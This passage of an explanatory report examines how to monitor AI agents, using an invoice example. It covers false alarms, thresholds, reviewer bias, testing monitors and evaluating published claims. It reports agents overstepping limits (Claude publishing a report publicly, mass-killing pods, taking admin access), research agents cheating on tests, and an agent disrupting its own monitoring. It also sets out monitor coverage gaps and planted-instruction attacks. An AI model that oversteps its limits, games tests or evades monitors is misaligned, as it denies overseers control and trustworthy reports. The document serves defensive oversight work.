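| Second monitor keeps 5% of false alarms | 90 | 250 | 17 hours | 27% |
| Second monitor keeps 50% of false alarms | 90 | 2,500 | 130 hours | 3% |

With either version of the second monitor, the company misses about ten harmful actions a day instead of five. In return, it gets a review queue that three people could handle in the better case but that still needs 17 in the worse one. The worse case is likely if both monitors make the same mistakes, such as flagging every supplier that has changed its name. To check for this, the company has to test the second monitor on the first monitor's false alarms. A test on randomly chosen harmless actions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the second monitor might flag very few of those.

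A second check can realistically remove about 95% of the first check's false alarms. Claude Code's second check did so while keeping about 89% of the true alarms. Anthropic used the same model and input for both checks and changed only the final instruction, so giving the model time to reason may be enough to clear many false alarms.

The second monitor probably shouldn't see the first one's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. If the second monitor receives only flagged actions, it could still infer the first verdict, so the company could mix in some actions that the first monitor allowed.

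### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors return a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before a person reviews the action. A lower threshold catches more bad actions but also flags more good ones.

The simplest way to choose is to compare costs. If *p* is the probability that an action is bad, *C* the cost of reviewing it and *M* the cost of missing it, review pays when

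p > C / M

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to checking a short financial brief. A full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error means a loss equivalent to 600 minutes, so checking is worthwhile once more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. This threshold holds only if the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *r*, the threshold rises to C / (rM).

Suppose a clerk's time costs $40 an hour, so a three-minute invoice review costs $2, and a missed bad invoice costs $8,400. If the clerk catches every bad invoice, review breaks even when one invoice in 4,200 is bad. If the clerk catches only a quarter of them, it breaks even at one in 1,050. At those costs, the company with a million actions a day should review all 5,095 of its alarms, since one in 54 is real.

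When a miss is much worse than an extra review, this rule means reviewing nearly everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found this when testing a monitor for coding agents on 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Turan counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and under that weighting the best policy was to send almost every action to a person.

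The cost rule assumes a company can always buy more review time. If the time is fixed, the company can rank actions and review them from the top until time runs out. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated this for social media, ranking posts by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hateful posts in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. For invoices, it makes sense to rank by expected loss, which puts a 1% chance of losing $84,000 far ahead of a 10% chance of losing $400.

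The company therefore has one threshold based on costs and another based on the reviewers' available time, and it has to use the higher one. If the threshold based on time is much higher, the company is letting through actions that would be worth checking. It then needs more reviewers or a better monitor, or it has to give its agents less to do.

A company can't work out how many reviewers it needs from accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two systems to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

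Reviewing more cases can also make each review less reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, then becomes less reliable with each additional one. When that number was 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of actions let 22% through. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real people. Some evidence supports the assumption, since the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as the requests mounted up.

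An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the monitor sent 88% of routine actions to review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions added. When the monitor sent only 26%, the attack began to succeed only after the attacker had added about 100. A sudden flood of alarms may therefore be part of an attack, and pausing the agent is safer than asking the reviewer to work faster.

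By contrast, the company with 400 invoices a day probably has its threshold set too high, since a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives its clerk only one or two false alarms a day. If Anthropic's rates carried over to invoices, using the quick first check alone would reduce misses from 17% to 6.6%, but it would also flag 8.5% of the good invoices. That is about 34 a day, which would take an hour and forty minutes to review. With one bad invoice in 500, the company would catch one more bad invoice about every twelve days, at a cost of about $780. This is well below $8,400, and worth paying if the clerk can still recognise a bad invoice when 45 of every 46 alarms are false.

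The company should count false alarms again whenever it changes what the monitor reads. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate accounts of how the work was done made some of the overseer models reject more correct work, but didn't make the overseers miss more errors. Adding such accounts to what a monitor reads can therefore overload the review queue with false alarms, even if the threshold stays the same.

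### What an alarm should set off

The cost rule also helps to choose between the responses that IMDA mentions, from scheduled review to termination. Each response has its own cost and prevents a different loss. The figures here are invented:

| Response | Cost of the response | Loss it could prevent | Worth it when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the payment to a weekly review | $2 | $100 (a small overcharge, claimed back later) | 2% |
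| Hold the payment for a clerk | $10, including the supplier's wait | $8,400 (a fraudulent invoice) | 0.12% |
| Stop the agent | $2,000 in late payments and manual work | $50,000 (a run of fraudulent invoices) | 4% |

Very little suspicion is enough to justify holding a payment, because a hold does little harm and a bad payment could lose a lot of money. Stopping the agent requires much stronger evidence. One doubtful invoice would rarely raise the chance that many more are coming to 4%, but three blocked payments in a row might.

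A monitor's score is usually not a probability, so the company has to check how often past payments with a given score turned out to be bad. It can only guess at thresholds until it has enough past payments to check.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions. People would review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, that reach outside the organisation, or that the system rates as uncertain. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for a similar approach in which people review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

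One of IMDA's case studies describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent does this in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent. But CodeBuddy asks again if a later command resembles an approved one and looks suspicious.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they will review each request more carefully. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked accepted 40% of those that went beyond its task. Another group wrote policies specifying which actions needed their approval, and accepted 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. The two groups saw different selections of actions, so this comparison doesn't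 prove that writing a policy made people careless. But among the first 94 participants, the overall share of overreach blocked was also 25 percentage points lower with policies.

Stopping an agent also has to stop any agents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents may otherwise keep running with nobody in charge of them. For example, a subagent could still be paying invoices hours after a company halts its orchestrator. Gradient Institute recommends passing the shutdown signal down the chain of agents and giving each agent a time limit, after which it stops by itself.

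### How people review an AI's verdicts

Some of the best evidence on automation bias comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Each of 167 professional security analysts sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a note that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons.

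When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. The agent's false alarms had much less effect. Analysts who saw one called the harmless email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for those without AI, a difference that chance could explain.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little from seeing emails the agent has cleared. On a realistic mix of emails, analysts who reviewed only the flagged ones found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. However, Microsoft sells the agent, and if nobody looks at cleared emails, nobody will discover the malicious ones it wrongly clears. A company could instead have someone check a small random sample of cleared actions without seeing the monitor's verdict.

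Records from a working security centre fit this pattern. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts and their AI assistant agreed on 72 tickets and disagreed outright on seven. In all seven, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. At least one of those alarms was clearly wrong, and the paper presents the correction as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant. But the disagreements show vigilance only about alarms, because none of them involved an analyst finding a threat that the assistant had cleared.

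Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

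People don't always defer to AI, though. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in only 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice. The strength of automation bias depends on the task. It also depends on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Overruling a monitor should therefore be as easy as agreeing with it. IMDA suggests that reviewers give a written reason before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. Requiring a reason only for rejections would encourage reviewers to approve.

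A high score can also make good work look bad. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same paper, with a report from a fictitious AI detector. Teachers gave the paper lower marks when the reported figure was 87% AI-written than when it was 7%. A clerk who sees a fraud risk of 87% above an ordinary invoice may also find faults in it.

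The information reviewers see alongside the verdict also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny agents' requests. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

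Reviewers who saw only a short description of each action approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took about 16 seconds per decision. With the user's original instructions and a full log of events, they approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. A third display contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. Reviewers who used it approved 24% and took 33 seconds, though the drop in approvals from 32.5% could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and reviewers would probably be less alert at work, where almost all requests are safe.

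Another protection is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order with 12 experts who scored teaching videos. The experts gave their own scores, then saw an AI judge's, some of which the researchers had falsified. The unaltered AI scores made the experts more accurate, and the experts tended to agree less with the falsified ones. But they had also been warned that the AI could be wrong, and no comparison group saw the AI's scores first, so it isn't clear how much the order helped.

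The invoice clerk could follow the same sequence. The screen would show the invoice, the order and a question, such as whether anyone had asked for the deep clean, and reveal the monitor's verdict only after the clerk had answered. The queue should include a few invoices that the monitor had allowed, because if every invoice were flagged, the clerk would know the verdict before answering.

### When review exists only on paper

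Even if a company assigns a reviewer to every alarm, almost no review may take place. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically.

IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take. A low override rate may mean reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

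The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many actions are bad. When only one alarm in 54 is real, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 98% of the time, and their record will look almost the same as a careful colleague's. With the better second monitor, 27% of alarms are real, so the two records would look clearly different within a day. Reducing false alarms therefore saves reviewers time and also makes their work easier to check.

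Response times also need to be compared with how long the cases take to review. A clerk who spends four seconds each on cases that need three minutes can't be reading them. But a short review isn't necessarily a poor one. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the best-performing group was faster than the group with the chronological log.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting in advance the maximum number of cases that one reviewer can handle in a given period, at each level of risk. The company then tracks how long requests wait in the queue, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour, how long they spend on each, and how often they escalate or overrule. It also tracks how many seeded faults they catch, which is the most direct measure. If the load exceeds the maximum, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers.

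For example, if each person reviews at most 80 alarms a day, which takes four hours, the company would need 64 reviewers for the first monitor alone and five with the better second monitor. If it has only ten reviewers, it knows before launch that it can't run the first monitor alone at that threshold.

Gradient Institute also advises leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. For example, an accounts clerk might process invoices by hand every Friday morning, which would also mean someone could still do the job during an outage.

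### Who monitors the monitors?

An obvious objection to using AI to monitor AI is that the monitor is also a fallible model. If the working agent needs a monitor because it is fallible, then so does the monitor, and so does every further monitor the company adds. If the company stops at some layer, nothing monitors the last model, and it is fair to ask why the company trusts that model when it didn't trust the agent.

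A layer can be useful without being perfect, but extra layers help only if their errors differ. The objection therefore holds for a stack of similar models. If 5% of bad actions fool every model the company uses, adding layers can't bring the miss rate below 5%, and each layer still adds cost and false alarms.

A layer of oversight doesn't have to repeat the work of the layer below. Canada's call for oversight of the monitoring, for example, doesn't require a second verdict on every payment. A person can spend a few hours each week checking whether the monitor is running, whether its alarm rate has changed, and whether a sample of its verdicts was right.

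A chain of AI monitors has to end in something other than another model. One good option is a person with the power to stop the system. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, this person needs to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, take away an agent's tools, undo actions that haven't yet taken effect, and switch to manual work. A reviewer who can only approve or reject single payments has none of these powers. The Government of Canada adds that the off switch must be outside the agent.

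The other is a fixed limit, such as a rule that the gateway never pays more than $20,000 a day in total to suppliers added in the past month. Applying this rule requires no interpretation, so nothing written in an invoice can override it, and it caps the loss from new suppliers even if the agent, the monitor and the clerk all fail. Somebody still has to choose the number and control who can change it, but a person can check a single number far more easily than a model's judgement.

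Some fixed limits still depend on a model's judgment. Anthropic's Claude Code has "hard denies", which are categories of action that the monitor should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A language model decides whether an action belongs to one of these categories. If it mistakes an outside service for an internal one, the hard deny doesn't apply.

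People may be no better than AI as the final check, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is a strong argument against relying on a person who clicks through hundreds of requests. It is weaker against a manager who reads a weekly report and can shut the agent down, because that task leaves time to think. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that guardian agents could watch for signs that human oversight is getting worse. That arrangement would be circular, with AI monitoring the people who monitor it. This is harmless if the agent can only report what it finds, though a rule engine would be enough to track response times and override rates.

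### Who answers for a missed fraud

Suppose the monitor allows a fraudulent invoice and the company loses $8,400. Singapore's framework and Canada's guide both keep responsibility with people, though neither is law and neither has a rule specifically for a monitor's mistakes.

IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable, together with the people who oversee the agent. In its example of how to divide the work within the organisation, leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams defend it, and users follow the rules and report problems. Under that division, the product team would answer for a monitor that nobody had tested on fraudulent invoices, and managers would answer for raising the threshold if they had done so to save money on clerks.

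Canada's guide is more specific. It always holds a designated human owner accountable, even when the agent acts by itself within its permissions. A delegate covers the owner's absences, and the department must have a way to pause the agent if it becomes unclear who owns it. When an owner leaves, somebody has to take over the agent explicitly, or the department pauses, reassigns or deactivates it.

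The guide doesn't say whether a monitor should have a different owner from the agent it watches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the AI's output is approved, which is a good reason to separate them. The head of accounts payable wants invoices paid on time and may prefer a lenient monitor. But with two owners, each could blame the other for the $8,400. The company could settle this in advance by making the head of accounts payable responsible for every payment and the finance controller responsible for the monitor's miss rate.

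*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends assigning accountability to roles in advance, because an investigation may never find one decisive mistake. It adds that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it accountable, so blaming the monitor would leave nobody responsible. Blaming the clerk isn't much better if the invoice was the three-hundredth alarm of the day. Canada's guide asks departments to plan how much oversight they need and how to staff it. Whoever approved that plan should answer for a workload that made careful review impossible.

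If the company buys its monitor from a supplier, IMDA suggests considering performance guarantees in the contract. The supplier might then owe compensation if the monitor missed more fraud than the contract allowed, but the company would still be accountable for any fraudulent payment the monitor missed.

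## Testing whether the monitoring works

The invoice company now has a monitor, a gateway with fixed rules, alarm thresholds and a clerk. It would learn very little from six weeks without an alarm after launch, because the log would look the same whether the monitor missed every bad invoice or there were none to catch. To find out whether the setup works, the company has to submit bad invoices of its own and count how many get paid. Few published claims about monitors include enough detail to be checked this way. The best-documented monitor is the one in Claude Code, and its measured miss rate runs from about 6% to 81%, depending on the test.

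### Deciding what counts as harmful

Before testing, the company should list the payments the monitor has to stop. The list might include a bill for work nobody ordered, a price above the order, a pro forma invoice, and an old invoice resubmitted under a new number. The company also has to decide what counts as stopping a payment. The monitor succeeds if it refers the payment to the clerk, but the whole system succeeds only if the clerk then refuses to pay.

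The list should cover causes as well as actions. Anthropic gives four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, it makes a mistake about what its action will affect, it obeys a planted instruction, or it pursues a goal of its own (which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice). An agent might pay a disputed invoice for any of these reasons, and a monitor that catches the payment when it's a mistake may still miss it when the agent is obeying a planted instruction.

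Past incidents are an obvious source of harms to test for. Anthropic learned that its research agents could cheat by taking test answers from a remote server and by picking out favourable results. It then had Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating in about 1,600 transcripts. However, past incidents cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has already noticed.

### Building labelled cases

The company next collects good and bad invoices with known answers. Two people should label each invoice independently, using the original paperwork. It is better to report disputed invoices as a separate group than to drop them, because dropping them would leave only easy invoices in the test.

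Anthropic took its 52 real cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be the kind that a monitor misses too. The set is also small. Claude Code's monitor has more than twenty default rules about what to block, so 52 cases spread evenly would give fewer than three per rule.

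Using a language model to label the cases is cheaper but can hide the monitor's misses. If both models mistake a pro forma invoice for a bill, the test counts the monitor's approval as correct. The consistency floor can expose some of these shared errors without labels, but people still have to check a sample.

Some test cases should be hidden from whoever builds the monitor. When Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's monitor, it withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that after it changed the monitor, the monitor caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic would not have found these new misses by retesting only the attacks that the monitor had missed before.

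### Seeding faults into real traffic

A seeded fault is a known bad action inserted on purpose as a test. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers were seeded faults. They existed only as text on the screen, so approving one didn't run it.

The invoice company can do much the same. Someone outside the accounts department keeps the list of seeded invoices. The gateway treats them like any other invoice until the verdict arrives, then records the result and cancels the payment. As a backup, the company can list one of its own bank accounts for the invented suppliers in the register, so that any money sent to them returns to the company.

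The planted invoices have to look ordinary, because models often suspect that they are being tested and a supplier called "Test Ltd" would confirm it. They also have to be rare, because a clerk who sees sixty frauds in one morning will start looking for them. The company could run its monitor over 300 old cases in an afternoon, but planting 300 faulty invoices at five a day among 400 real ones would take sixty working days.

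A bad invoice planted in the company's inbox reaches the working agent first, and the agent may reject it before the monitor sees it. If the agent accepts only 10% of them, 300 planted invoices give the monitor just 30 to judge. The company should therefore also send the monitor, directly, bad payments that the agent proposed in the past.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The company measures the miss rate on the seeded faults and the false-alarm rate on ordinary invoices. It needs both from the same version of the monitor at the same threshold. The miss rate alone can be misleading, because a monitor that refused half of all payments at random would catch half of the bad invoices but also refuse half of the good ones.

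Nearly all ordinary traffic is good, so it is enough for measuring false alarms, but it contains too few bad cases to be much use for measuring misses. If one invoice in 500 is bad and the monitor misses 17% of the bad ones, a clerk who rechecked 300 invoices would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding even one miss.

### Testing the agents and monitors together

Testing each agent separately doesn't test the whole system. Anthropic built a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team out of agents with different roles, and found that the groups produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from real cases that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that harmless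 quirks in single agents might compound into results nobody wanted. In an accounts department, one agent might forward every invoice it can read and another might treat anything forwarded as approved, though each would pass a test alone.

There is no standard way to test whether the monitoring works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends controls that depend on filling gaps in current methods, and it lists multi-agent evaluation as one of those gaps.

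Testing the monitor alone can leave out a lot, as a stress test of Claude Code shows. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test, which used 128 ambiguous requests based on four routine jobs: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting build files. The testers varied how specific each request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took 253 actions with the monitor switched on. The monitor blocked 27 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, a miss rate of 81%. It also wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%.

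Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. Among those, the miss rate was 70.3%, or 64 misses. The other 51 harmful actions went through unchecked. Machine Heart reports that many of the risky changes were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier by design.

The miss rate in normal use may differ from 81%, because the requests were deliberately vague and the result depends on judgements about what a vague request permits. Claude Opus made those judgements, and people verified them. But even a classifier that reasoned better would have missed the 51 unchecked actions.

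### Breaking things on purpose

The company should also test what happens when a part fails. It can shut the monitor down, delay its reply beyond two minutes, make it return nonsense, disconnect the supplier register, fill up the log server, or leave the clerk's queue unattended for a day. Before each test, staff write down the expected result, which is usually that the gateway holds the payment and somebody receives an alert. The test fails if the payment goes through or if nobody notices the problem.

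OpenAI had a failure of roughly this kind in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that two internal coding tasks exposed ways to disrupt monitoring of agents' behaviour, and that nothing stopped either run automatically. In one task, the trouble came from a misunderstanding, as a GPT-6.1 Sol agent had interpreted too broadly an instruction against sending Slack messages. OpenAI then revised one of its review checks. One security researcher objected that a company can't rely on a monitor that the monitored agent can switch off.

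A simple precaution is to submit one obviously bad invoice every hour. If no refusal arrives, the gateway pauses all payments until a person finds out why.

### Repeating the tests

A test result applies only to the combination of agent, monitor, instructions and records that was tested. Changing any of them can change the miss rate, even if the change improves the system in other ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, so even the tests that the system passed easily are worth repeating.

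The company should run the whole set after every model change, and a smaller set each week in case a supplier has altered a rented model without announcing it. Part of the set should stay the same so that results are comparable, and part should be new because staff will otherwise gradually adjust the monitor's instructions until it passes the test on the repeated invoices. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits, because each method has gaps.

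### What no misses in 300 proves

Suppose the monitor catches all 300 seeded faults. If its true miss rate is *m* and the faults are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰

If the miss rate were 1%, the chance of a clean result would be about 5%, and at higher miss rates it would be lower. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1%, but not that it is zero.

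The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of faults, *n*. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

A single miss raises the limit by more than half:

| Seeded faults | Highest plausible miss rate, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
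| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

A 1% miss rate would be a good result for the invoice company. With 400 invoices a day and one in 500 bad, it would mean missing about one bad invoice every six months. For the company whose agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, it would mean missing one harmful action a day.

The rule assumes that faults are independent, and in many tests they aren't. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, attacked coding agents with planted instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. Treating the attempts as independent gives a limit of 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario will often end the same way. If they always did, the test would have only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

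The result is also weak evidence about the monitor, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks switched off. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer, although the second setting also includes the sandbox, which may account for part of the drop. To measure what a monitor adds, testers have to run the same attacks without it.

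A clean result also applies only to the kinds of fault tested. A test with three hundred duplicate invoices doesn't measure whether the monitor would catch forged delivery notes, and the zeros in Zanolini's payment tests apply only to the attacks in that study.

### The claims for meta-governance

The strongest published claims for meta-governance come from the four people who designed it, built the platform and evaluated it. In the AMCIS paper, Joshi and colleagues report that their sixteen governance agents detected over 97% of attacks across five types and kept policy compliance above 99% in fleets of up to 1,000 agents. These results come from simulations and prepared scenarios for particular industries.

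A detection rate of 97% is plausible but hard to interpret without the number of attacks. Three misses in 100 attacks would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to nearly 8%, while 300 misses in 10,000 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3.3%. If the figure is an average, the monitor could also be weaker against one type of attack. For example, it would average 97% if it caught four types every time and a fifth 85% of the time. The headline figures also don't include a false-alarm rate.

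The compliance figure may overstate how much the governance agents help. If compliance means the share of all actions that follow policy, the invoice company would reach 99.8% without a monitor, because only one invoice in 500 is bad. The useful comparison is with the same simulated fleet when the governance agents are turned off.

In the ICLR paper, Joshi and colleagues report 100% compliance with safety-critical policies in "deployment scenarios" with more than 100 agents in finance, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. A perfect score on 50 tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the 3/n rule.

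The claim of 40% fewer safety incidents comes from Joshi and Shukla, and it concerns real deployments. There were three, run with industry partners:

| Deployment | Fewer safety incidents | Decisions needing intervention | Earlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare diagnostics | 40% | 2.3% | 4.2 days |
| Financial risk assessment | 35% | 1.8% | 5.1 days |
| Legal document analysis | 45% | 3.1% | 4.9 days |

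Joshi and Shukla make the comparison with "systems using traditional external monitoring approaches", but don't explain whether these were the same companies' earlier systems or different systems running at the same time. If they were earlier systems, a better model or easier cases could have caused the same fall.

The paper also gives no incident counts, which are needed to judge whether a drop could be due to chance. If incidents fell from 10 to 6 over equal periods, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance nearly half the time. If they fell from 100 to 60, it would arise by chance about two times in a thousand. The longest deployment lasted six months, so small counts are quite possible. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the full statistics, but the version in the conference proceedings has no appendix.

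Incident counts also depend on who decides what an incident is. Governance agents that watch more closely could find more incidents and make their own system look worse. If the same agents classify incidents, they could also overlook the ones they failed to prevent. To check the counts, an outsider would need a definition fixed in advance, the number of incidents and total decisions for each system, and the name of whoever did the counting. For the simulations, a file listing every attack and the verdict on it would answer most of the questions.

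Joshi and Shukla's coding experiments are somewhat easier to assess because they give rates with and without governance. Memory-safety faults fell from 42.7% to 14.4% when the code was meant to be efficient, and cryptographic errors fell from 21.1% to 4.0% when it was meant to be secure. These effects are large, but they concern the quality of generated code and don't show that a monitor can stop an agent from doing something harmful.

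### Claude Code's monitor in use

Anthropic has published more about its monitor's mistakes than most developers have. The results of the main tests are:

| Test | Who ran it | Harmful actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
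| Ambiguous requests, whole system | Outside testers | 142 | 81% |

The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, described earlier, came from Apollo Research's synthetic attacks. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

The tests used different versions of the software, so the table ranks them only roughly, but the pattern makes sense. The monitor does well when an action is clearly bad, such as sending passwords to an unknown address, and badly when whether the action is bad depends on what the user meant. In an accounts department, a monitor would probably catch a forged invoice more easily than it could judge a charge for "additional deep clean, as discussed", which depends on what was agreed.

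Anthropic also describes three of Claude's actions that the monitor stopped inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. When somebody asked for read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the monitor can catch serious mistakes, but not how many it missed.

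Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. The monitor also did better in the tester study, but the size of the gap is less certain.

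Raw counts of refusals can mislead because they include false alarms. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a refusal, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal. If Gusto's sessions are that long, false alarms alone could explain the figure.

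### OpenAI's monitors, and a look inside

OpenAI's published figures are mostly about how smoothly its monitors run. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with the reviewing agent than with manual approval. This is much more convenient, but Codex would stop even less often if the reviewer approved everything. More encouragingly, OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, although employees probably report the most obvious cases.

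OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer internal system with four automated layers: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, brings in people to attack it, and audits current traffic. The audits are important because tests on recorded incidents can't reveal behaviour that was never recorded.

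*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review of an earlier version of this system. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They focused on how much of the agents' activity the monitor covered and whether an agent could disable it.

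According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through OpenAI's main programming interface was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. For internal Codex agents, the estimate was 99.2%.

Between May and July, a gap in the system probably left OpenAI unable to monitor around 10% of the Codex traffic it meant to monitor. The estimate is rough because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed for a better one. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the visitors arrived, and closed it during the exercise. Reassuringly, the monitor returned errors on fewer than 0.2% of requests, and with a few minor exceptions it received the full record that the agents had.

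The share of harmful actions a monitor catches is limited by how much of the traffic it reads. If harmful actions are spread evenly, a monitor that reads 90% of the traffic and catches 95% of the harmful actions it reads will catch 85.5% overall. The real figure may be lower, because an agent trying to evade the monitor would act in the traffic the monitor doesn't read.

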